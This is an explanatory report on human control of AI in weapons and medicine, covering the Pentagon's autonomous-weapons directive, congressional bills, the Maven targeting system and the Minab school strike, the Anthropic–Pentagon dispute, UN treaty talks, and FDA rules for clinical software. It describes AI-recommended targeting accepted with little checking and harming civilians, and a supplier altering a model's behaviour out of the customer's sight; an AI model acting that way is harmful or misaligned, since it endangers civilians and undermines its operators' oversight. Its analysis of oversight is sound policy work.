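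Before development, the officials would need to know how the drone distinguishes a tank from a tractor, and what it does if it searches for half an hour and finds nothing, or if jamming cuts it off from its operator. Before fielding, they would need results from tests with decoys, camouflage and jamming, and evidence that operators understood the drone's mistakes.

If the officials approved, a unit could launch the drone without anyone confirming each tank. The commander would exercise judgement by choosing the square and the hour and considering who else might be there. If the Army later wanted the drone to hunt supply lorries as well, or to work in a city, the drone would probably need a new review because the targets or surroundings would have changed.

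The Army could avoid senior review, in which three of the Pentagon's top officials examine a weapon, by building a drone that waits for an operator to pick out particular tanks. That drone might differ from an autonomous version by only one software setting. A drone with both modes would need the review, because the directive covers any weapon with an autonomous mode unless its use is exempt.

### What counts as "appropriate"

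The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (*Arms Control Today*) that the standard has lacked a clear definition. The worry is that officials could approve almost any weapon and call the level of judgement appropriate.

The US government usually replies that the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon, the kind of warfare and the setting. The two examples support this. If a sailor had to approve every burst from the ship's gun, a missile might hit before the gun fired. The drone's operator may have several minutes to look at a tank, and a mistake could kill civilians if the drone is flying over villages. A single rule strict enough for the drone could make the gun useless.

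That is a good argument against one fixed level of human judgement for all weapons, but not against the Pentagon publishing a level for each type, such as a minimum time for an operator to intervene or a maximum area for a drone to search. The directive does not require officials to publish their reasons for approving a weapon, or even a list of the weapons they have approved, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials have applied the word "appropriate".

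### The revision ordered in June 2026

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, and it is not publicly known what has changed, if anything. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

The memorandum also ordered yearly reviews, and one stated purpose of these is to keep up with "the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". The reviews could loosen or tighten the rules. A more capable weapon may need less supervision because it makes fewer mistakes, or more supervision because people give it a wider range of tasks.

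Other decisions in 2026 suggest that the Pentagon wants to move faster. According to Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January contains the line "speed wins" and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office of the director of operational test and evaluation by two-thirds. The fielding review depends on the standards for realistic testing that this office oversees, so the cut could weaken the review even if the directive stayed the same.

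Basumallik and colleagues describe three annual defence laws that require the Pentagon to report to Congress on autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2024 law requires it to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. The fiscal 2025 law requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those that received a waiver. The fiscal 2026 law requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reason, the weapon concerned and the expected duration. According to AGORA, the 2026 law also adds legal reviews to the provisions on annual reporting.

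So if the Pentagon has quietly revised the directive, the committees should already know. These laws do not give the public the same access. The notice of a waiver must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, but the committees that receive it need not publish it. Basumallik and colleagues point out another gap: the Pentagon does not have to tell Congress when a waiver lasts longer than first expected. They suggest requiring an update in such cases, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

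### The Senate and House bills for fiscal 2027

The National Defense Authorization Act is the annual law that sets US defence policy. Because Congress nearly always passes it, legislators add rules to it that might not pass on their own. In June 2026 the House and Senate armed services committees included provisions on autonomous weapons in their drafts of the act for fiscal 2027.

The Senate committee's draft would turn much of the directive into law. The Pentagon can rewrite or cancel the directive itself, but it would need Congress to change the law. According to Liang, the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also make the existing senior review a legal requirement, set criteria for testing, and require the Pentagon to keep a record of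 failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft makes the standard more specific by requiring systems to allow human supervision, provide a way to intervene or stop, and include fail-safes that let people take manual control. Systems would also have to send enough data for monitoring and keep records of how they selected targets. These requirements would change little for the ship's gun but could change a great deal for the drone. The directive allows senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon that nobody can supervise after launch, provided that it keeps to the intended limits or stops. The Senate's list could rule out a drone designed to keep searching for targets after jamming has cut its link, depending on how the Pentagon and the courts interpreted "supervision".

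The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, so the committee was not trying to stop the military from using such weapons. The draft's wording largely follows a bill from Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It also borrows from the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), a separate bill on human judgement that Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June. Kelly wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

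The House committee's draft is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year from enactment to update its policy, compared with the 90 days the president had allowed. The new policy would have to preserve "existing human command responsibility" and include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. Those procedures would help investigators after a mistaken strike, but they would not guarantee that the person identified had enough time or information to prevent it.

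The House draft is broader than the directive in one respect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the draft would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, even where a person makes the final choice.

According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Senate draft does not directly address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still use it. They suggest that Congress could write all or part of the directive into law while keeping some power to waive it. They also suggest that a detailed law could expire after one or two years so that legislators had to review it. An expiry date would protect the Pentagon from outdated rules but also give opponents of the rules a regular chance to let them lapse.

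Gillibrand's bill would be stricter than either draft on who must approve a weapon. It treats all autonomous weapons, including supervised ones, as "high-consequence", so a new ship's gun would lose its exemption. An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman would have to approve a weapon in writing before deployment. The Pentagon would then notify Congress 15 days before first use, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances, and name the people accountable for the system. But the bill would require only one senior signature, while the directive requires three at each stage.

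### Nuclear launch

The Senate draft would also forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang notes that Democratic and Republican legislators sought a similar ban in 2023. Congress would set the level of human judgement itself instead of leaving it to officials, so no under secretary could decide that an automatic launch was appropriate.

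The ban covers only the decision to launch. Software could still help to choose the targets, which Gillibrand's separate bill sought to prohibit. The wording quoted would also not stop the military from using AI to detect an incoming attack. A president with ten minutes to respond to a false warning from such a system would still make the decision, but would base it on that warning.

### The compromise text

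Negotiators worked from the Senate committee's bill and the version the House passed on 22 July. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The same day, Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the versions of the bill released by the two chambers still differed.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes several sections on autonomy in its procurement and research provisions. Section 113 concerns standards for networked, autonomous weapons that defend against small drones. Section 226 covers operational autonomy for uncrewed surface vessels, and section 241 calls for a plan and report on reconnaissance and security units built around drones. Judging by their titles, these sections cover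 equipment and how forces will use it, not who must approve an attack.

The Senate committee had put its main requirements for human oversight in section 1653 of its own bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The committee's leaders did not list the surviving provisions when they announced the compromise. It is not yet confirmed whether the oversight requirements or the nuclear-launch ban survived, and neither had become law by 8 December.

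## Target recommendations, treaty talks and the dispute over human control

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that select and engage targets. A program that only recommends targets usually falls outside it, even if the officer who approves the recommendations barely looks at them.

US doctrine divides targeting into six phases, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis. Commanders set objectives, and their staff list targets and work out which weapons could hit them. The commander then decides what to attack, a unit plans and carries out the strike, and analysts assess the result. Software can do much of the staff's work. It might compare satellite images with a database, label a building as a barracks, rank it above 500 others and suggest a missile. If an officer approves the building and the missile flies to the building's coordinates, the missile is at most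 a semi-autonomous weapon, and the software does not need senior review.

The officer is legally the decision-maker but sees only the targets that the software put on the list, perhaps with a short description in place of the evidence. The directive does not distinguish between an officer with ten buildings to check in an afternoon, who can open the images for each one, and an officer with several hundred, who will probably approve most of the list as it stands.

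One reason for leaving such software out is that a recommendation cannot hurt anyone until a person acts on it. Another is that intelligence staff drew up target lists long before they had computers.

### Treating the whole chain as a weapon

CSIS argues that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that controls it. This software combines sensor feeds, assigns tasks to hundreds or thousands of drones and may eventually choose what to attack and with which weapon. Officials who examined the drone and the software separately could conclude that neither was an autonomous weapon, because the drone does not select targets and the software carries no explosives.

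CSIS would therefore extend the definition to any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is in a munition or in the software commanding one. That software would then have to meet the directive's standards for testing and control. CSIS wants American forces to experiment with autonomy now rather than slow the technology down, because Russia is already learning from fully autonomous drones in Ukraine.

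One objection is that the definition would still miss software that only makes recommendations, because an officer's click counts as intervention, however hurried. Elsewhere CSIS would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That broader scope would include recommendation software, but might also include a program that schedules fuel for bombers.

Another practical objection is that targeting software and its data change constantly, so officers might have to work with dangerously old data while updates waited for tests and approvals. It would also be harder to say who operates the weapon if the weapon included every sensor, database and analyst between a satellite and a missile.

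The House committee's draft defence bill takes a narrower approach, with separate guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences the use of force. This fits the problem better, because the guidelines could address what a reviewer needs to see without treating a database as a weapon.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, built on software from the US company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan attacks. It played a large part in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. CSIS notes that the deputy defense secretary made Maven a formal Pentagon programme in March, during the war.

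*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. A thousand a day is about one every 86 seconds. This rate shows how much checking there was to do, but not how long anyone spent checking a target, since many people work at once and planners prepare targets before a war.

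Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". By July he was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and the war was still going on in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. He also thought officers had too little time to make sure each target was legitimate.

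### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, a US attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts exceed 170.

The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016 it became a separate school, with its own fence, public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as part of the base. According to Just Security, officers at Central Command reportedly used that listing to set the coordinates without checking it against recent images.

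Press reports based on unnamed sources give several explanations for the mistake:

- Officers ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency", although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained the alerts. CNN's account of this appears in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note, and the military's systems did not share information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this from the Los Angeles Times.
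- Staff rushed the targeting and relied too heavily on Maven, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation whom IBTimes UK's *Overreliance on Palantir AI System Contributed to US Strike* (2026) cites.

These explanations could all be true, but they call for different remedies. If the analyst's note never reached the officers, a slower review of the same screen might not have helped, and the military needs to connect its databases. If the warnings were on the screen, the officers needed more time or a rule that made them stop.

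Old data can also cause such mistakes without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up these errors. He thought the greatest danger was that nobody would check the results afterwards.

Maven's exact role in the strike is unclear. Officials said early on that an AI error was unlikely. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*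 (2026).

Maven reportedly also ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder repeats reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets and instead works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

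President Trump at first blamed Iran, but the missile that hit the school was apparently a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. In early July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. On 13 July members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

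Without those findings, it is not publicly known whether Maven put the school on the list or only passed on the old label. It is also unclear what the approving officer saw and whether anyone checked the target again between missiles. Just Security describes three hits, the second on a prayer room where the principal had moved the children, while the Associated Press has confirmed only that at least one US missile struck the school.

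### What the law of war requires of the person who decides

The law of war puts its duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack, whether or not they use software. Additional Protocol I gives the fullest statement of the three rules that matter most here. The United States has not joined that treaty, but Just Security treats the relevant provisions as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

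Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Its use ten years earlier is not enough to make it one. If there is doubt about whether a school is a military objective, the attacker must presume that it is civilian.

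Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An officer who believed the Minab building was an empty barracks might have expected almost no civilian deaths. The officer could have weighed the harm against the advantage correctly and still produced a worthless assessment, because that belief was false.

Precautions are meant to prevent this. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and take constant care to spare civilians. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A crew under missile attack can check very little, but the Minab school was a fixed building in a planned attack, and public satellite images showed its use. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The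 military could reply that its staff had a thousand targets to deal with that day, but that defence is weak if commanders chose the number.

According to Just Security, targeting officers, military lawyers and the commander who approves the strike share the duty to verify targets. None of them can delegate it to a program. But a lawyer who reviews a file based on a wrong label will probably approve it, so having several people review a strike may add little protection if they all rely on the same database.

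A breach of these rules is not automatically a war crime. Under the US approach, a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is military can satisfy the rule of distinction. A Just Security article argues that a prosecution under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, would probably fail because it would require proof of intent. It also argues that commanders probably would not be liable for their subordinates' crimes. However, it applies the statute's test for civilian superiors, who must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it, rather than the looser "should have known" test for military commanders. Both tests require that a subordinate committed a crime. The article considers a court martial for dereliction of duty more realistic because negligence can be enough.

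UN-appointed experts took a harsher view in September, finding "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. This does not prove that anyone meant to attack a school, because whoever targeted the building may have mistaken it for something else. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

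### Four standards for human control

The law of war does not specify how much control a person must keep over a weapon, and governments disagree about whether it should. The best-known proposal, "meaningful human control", has support from many campaigners and governments but no agreed definition. A strict version would require someone to understand the target and its surroundings and be able to stop the attack, while a looser one might require only a careful decision to launch.

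The United States uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. Judgement and control can differ greatly. A commander may use good judgement in sending a drone into an empty desert, then have no control over it once jamming cuts the link.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase, this lets the amount of human involvement vary with the circumstances. UN negotiators combine the rival terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in the title of a background paper listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

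The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants more specific rules. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would be legal, but with limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situation and scale of their use.

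The drone that searches a ten-kilometre square for one model of tank shows how the standards differ:

| Standard | Main supporters | Probable effect on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Campaigners, the ICRC and many governments | Under a strict reading, an operator must be able to assess the tank and stop the attack |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | United States | Legal after senior review, possibly with no link after launch |
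| Context-appropriate human involvement | United Kingdom | Easier to justify in a desert than among villages |
| Bans and limits | ICRC | Legal if predictable and kept to set targets, places and times, but banned if it hunts people |

The ICRC's limits are easier to check than the other standards. An investigator can find out whether a drone left its permitted area, but may argue for years about whether control was "meaningful". But the ICRC overstates its case when it writes that users of autonomous weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck", since a warship captain who switches on a Phalanx gun against incoming missiles has a fairly good idea of what it will strike.

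All four standards mainly address weapons that attack without further human approval. If an officer approved the Minab target, as seems likely, even the ICRC's proposed ban would not have applied to the strike.

### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of arms. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In August the UN and the ICRC jointly called for binding rules and said that the November review conference "offers the clearest path available", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

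The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference's group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology.

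Delegates argued over the wording of the mandate through the last night. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a majority began the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two on Saturday morning, the draft called for an "instrument" instead of a "protocol", but it still said "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

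Løvold, who favours a treaty, sees the result as a defeat. The ICRC (2026) also regretted it, while Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward". The Swiss view has some merit, because the group's previous mandate was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (reproduced by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, 2025), and now it has to write the instrument itself. But any member can still refuse to make the text binding in 2028.

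Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and write one without the countries that object. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 states in favour, although JURIST describes them more cautiously as supporting negotiations or being open to them. States took the same route to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China, whose autonomous weapons are among those that matter most, joined neither treaty.

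The ICRC cites a more hopeful precedent, the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which came before such weapons were in wide use. It may be too late to do the same for autonomous weapons, which the ICRC describes as already "spreading fast".

### What the United States and China said

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

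US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

"Involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to approving a weapon's design. Maven would probably meet the requirement already. Xi and President Biden had made a much clearer promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing.

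### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI can also try to limit how the military uses it. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions because it wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and held that the military chain of command, not a supplier, should decide how. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

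Anthropic was trying to restrict Claude's permission to act, which looked to the government like a claim to authority over military operations. Commanders, unlike Anthropic, answer to elected leaders for how they fight. They also need to know that a tool will work during an operation. The argument on Anthropic's side is that a model's maker may know better than its customer where the model is unreliable, and that a company is normally free to decide what it sells and on what terms.

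A supplier can restrict how its model is used through contract terms or by changing the model itself. The Pentagon can read contract terms before it buys and choose another supplier, but it may not notice a change to the model until the software behaves differently in use. The June memorandum's rule against unapproved modifications by suppliers is aimed at such changes.

Courts have so far ruled on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic under two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation of the company as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills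 Kramer.

The restriction on autonomous weapons might not have kept Claude out of Maven, where a person is supposed to approve each target. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

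## When medical software may advise, diagnose or act

The Pentagon's directive mostly leaves out software that only recommends targets. US medical device law also exempts some software that only makes recommendations, but only if a clinician can check the basis for them. Most other software that diagnoses or treats is a medical device, and its maker usually needs FDA permission to sell it.

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's current interpretation is in its guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026).

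### The four criteria

Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
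4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely mainly on them when deciding about a patient.

Whether software counts as a device can depend on how often the data it analyses are measured. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. The line is clearer for images. Software that analyses a scan is a device, but the agency does not intend to regulate software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis, provided a professional revises and finalises it.

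The recommendations must go to a professional. Software that advises patients or their carers is a device, even if it only suggests a mealtime insulin dose.

The fourth criterion, independent review, is the one that protects human judgement. The FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what the software is for, which patient data it uses and how they developed and tested it. A doctor should be able to tell whether the studies included patients like hers. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag any that are missing or unexpected. The agency also warns against information overload and advises putting the most relevant details first.

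Under this criterion, the maker has to make it possible for a doctor to review the software's recommendations, but the law on devices does not ensure that the doctor does so. A program would normally remain exempt even if a busy doctor accepted every recommendation without opening the explanation.

### Single recommendations

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software had to offer a list of options, because the agency considered a single answer a directive rather than a recommendation. Developers therefore seemed to need a list even when only one treatment made sense.

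The 2026 guidance keeps that interpretation, but the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. For example, a program may recommend a single antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

Software that gives a single recommendation is still a device, even where the FDA has chosen not to regulate it. As the law firm Covington points out, the FDA has not changed its reading of the statute. The agency could reverse its choice without going back to Congress. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a note from the law firm Cooley, therefore goes too far in concluding that such software can now fall outside the definition of a device.

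National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) points out that the guidance does not explain how to judge whether only one option is appropriate. This matters because a single answer is easier for a doctor to accept without thinking than a list, which reminds them that there are alternatives. Developers also have a commercial reason to decide that their software's answer is the only appropriate one.

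### Urgent decisions and automation bias

The FDA says software for critical, urgent decisions fails the independent review criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the basis of the advice. The agency links this to automation bias, which can lead a clinician to follow bad advice or fail to act because the system gave no prompt. It says the bias grows when there is no time to consider other information.

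Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the agency supports its concern with only one paper, published by an aerospace institute in 2004. The cited evidence is thin, although researchers have since tested clinicians with AI directly. But doctors' frequent need to decide quickly is a reason to regulate the software, because if a doctor has 90 seconds to act on an alarm, nearly all the checking has to happen before the hospital installs it.

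The rule on urgency is also why there were two versions of the guidance in January 2026. In 2022 the FDA had treated urgent software as failing the criterion on recommendations. On 6 January 2026 it moved the rule to the criterion on independent review but left a reference to urgency in the old place, which the National Law Review article suggested was an oversight. The FDA deleted that reference on 29 January and called the change a "minor correction". Software for urgent decisions is a device under either version. The new placement makes more sense, because urgency doesn't change whether the software's output is a recommendation.

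The FDA has not defined "time-critical", but one of its examples suggests roughly where the limit is. The agency does not intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours, the agency will regulate it as a device.

### An example on each side of the line

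The FDA describes a software program for patients with end-stage kidney disease. The software takes the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details from the medical record, compares them with practice guidelines, and gives the doctor a list of treatments. It uses no images or continuous readings. The doctor can see which guidelines it applies, how the patient's details match the conditions for each treatment, and whether any expected data were missing. The doctor's decision is not urgent. The program meets all four criteria, so its maker can sell it without asking the FDA.

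A second program suggests what to do after a patient's annual mammogram. It reads the written report and the medical record, not the image, and gives the doctor a list of non-urgent options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. However, the doctor cannot find out which details from the record it uses, whether the developers kept the training and test data separate, or which factors led to a particular suggestion. The program is a device because it fails the requirement for independent review, the only requirement it does not meet.

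The mammogram program may well be the more accurate of the two. Its maker can still apply to the FDA, whose staff can examine evidence that the doctor never sees. In effect, the law allows a regulator's check before sale to replace the clinician's check of each recommendation. On the same principle, the FDA can authorise devices whose conclusions no clinician checks.

### An eye test that no clinician has to interpret

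Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for this damage in photographs taken at an ordinary doctor's surgery. No clinician has to interpret the photographs. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software reports either that it has detected "more than mild" disease and the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it has not and the patient should return in 12 months.

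According to the University of Iowa Research Park (2018), the main trial involved about 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites in the United States. Researchers compared the software's results with diagnoses that specialists made from more detailed images. Abràmoff and Lavin report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that the software detected 87.2% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). The images were good enough to use for 96.1% of participants.

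These results beat the targets set before the trial, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Sensitivity beat its target only narrowly, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%.

Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have the disease. At these rates, the software would refer about 87 of the 100 and tell the other 13 to come back in a year. It would also refer about 84 people who do not have the disease. An eye specialist can correct an unnecessary referral within weeks, but nobody is due to look at the 13 missed cases until the next test. Without the software, though, some of the 87 might not have had their eyes examined at all that year.

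Other companies have followed. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, a copy of FDA data on a 2022 test, gives a sensitivity of 92.98% and a specificity of 91.36% in a study of 531 people. The two studies tested different patients, so these figures do not show that AEYE-DS is the better test.

### How the approved use limits the device

An FDA authorisation limits a device to a stated intended use. For a later version of the eye test, Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* records that healthcare providers may use it only with the Topcon NW400 camera, for adults who have diagnosed diabetes but no previous diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes). The authorisation does not cover children or other eye diseases, and it does not allow the software to treat anyone.

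The limits restrict the maker more than the doctor. A company may not market the test for children without new permission, but a doctor may generally use an authorised device for an unapproved purpose, because the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. The doctor has to justify that decision under state law and the ordinary standards of care.

A major change to the intended use requires a new submission to the FDA. For smaller changes, the agency can approve a "predetermined change control plan", which lists in advance what the maker may alter and how it must test the result. Such a plan is clearer than the Pentagon's rule that a weapon needs another senior review if it has changed "substantially". But the maker must predict its own updates, which is harder for software that learns or depends on another company's model.

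### Automated insulin delivery

A person still has to arrange the appointment after the eye test gives a diagnostic result, whereas an automated insulin controller changes the dose itself. The FDA puts these controllers in class II, the middle of its three risk classes, and applies "special controls", which are requirements specific to that type of device.

The controls also require treatment to remain safe if the controller loses contact with the pump or sensor, for example by returning to a dose programmed in advance. SmartAdjust's switch to the background dose is one such fallback. The maker must also show that the system handles faults properly during and after a loss of contact.

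The fallback works while the patient sleeps, but protects only against faults the system can detect. A sensor that keeps sending plausible but wrong readings would not trigger it, so the FDA also sets requirements for the sensors and pumps that work with these controllers.

The iLet system requires less work from patients than SmartAdjust with its meal calculator, because iLet users describe a meal as usual, more than usual or less than usual instead of counting carbohydrates. FDA records show that the agency cleared a version of the iLet pump, along with a change control plan, on 30 April 2026.

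### Assistive, augmentative and autonomous software

The American Medical Association (AMA) classifies software by how much of the clinician's work it does. Its three categories appear in an appendix to the CPT codes, which American doctors use for billing.

| Category | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data but draws no conclusions | A program that marks suspicious areas on a chest X-ray |
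| Augmentative | Analyses or measures data in a clinically useful way | A program that estimates blood flow to the heart from a CT scan |
| Autonomous | Interprets data and reaches a conclusion with no clinician involved at the time | The diabetic eye test |

A clinician must interpret the output of assistive and augmentative software. The AMA divides autonomous software into three levels. At the lowest level, the software offers a conclusion and a clinician has to act on it, as with the eye test. At the middle level, the software starts to manage the patient's care but alerts a clinician, who can override it. At the highest level, the software acts unless a clinician takes the initiative to object. An insulin controller is closest to the highest level, although the patient usually intervenes rather than a clinician.

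The categories depend on the software's role, not on how advanced it is. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a product built on a foundation model, a large AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The product only detects and locates suspected abnormalities, so it would count as assistive. The categories also don't reliably indicate how much harm the software could do. An assistive program that misses a brain bleed could do far more harm than an autonomous eye test that sends a healthy person to a specialist.

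### Software classes in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 classifies software mainly by the harm a wrong decision could cause, and has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Most remaining medical software is in class I.

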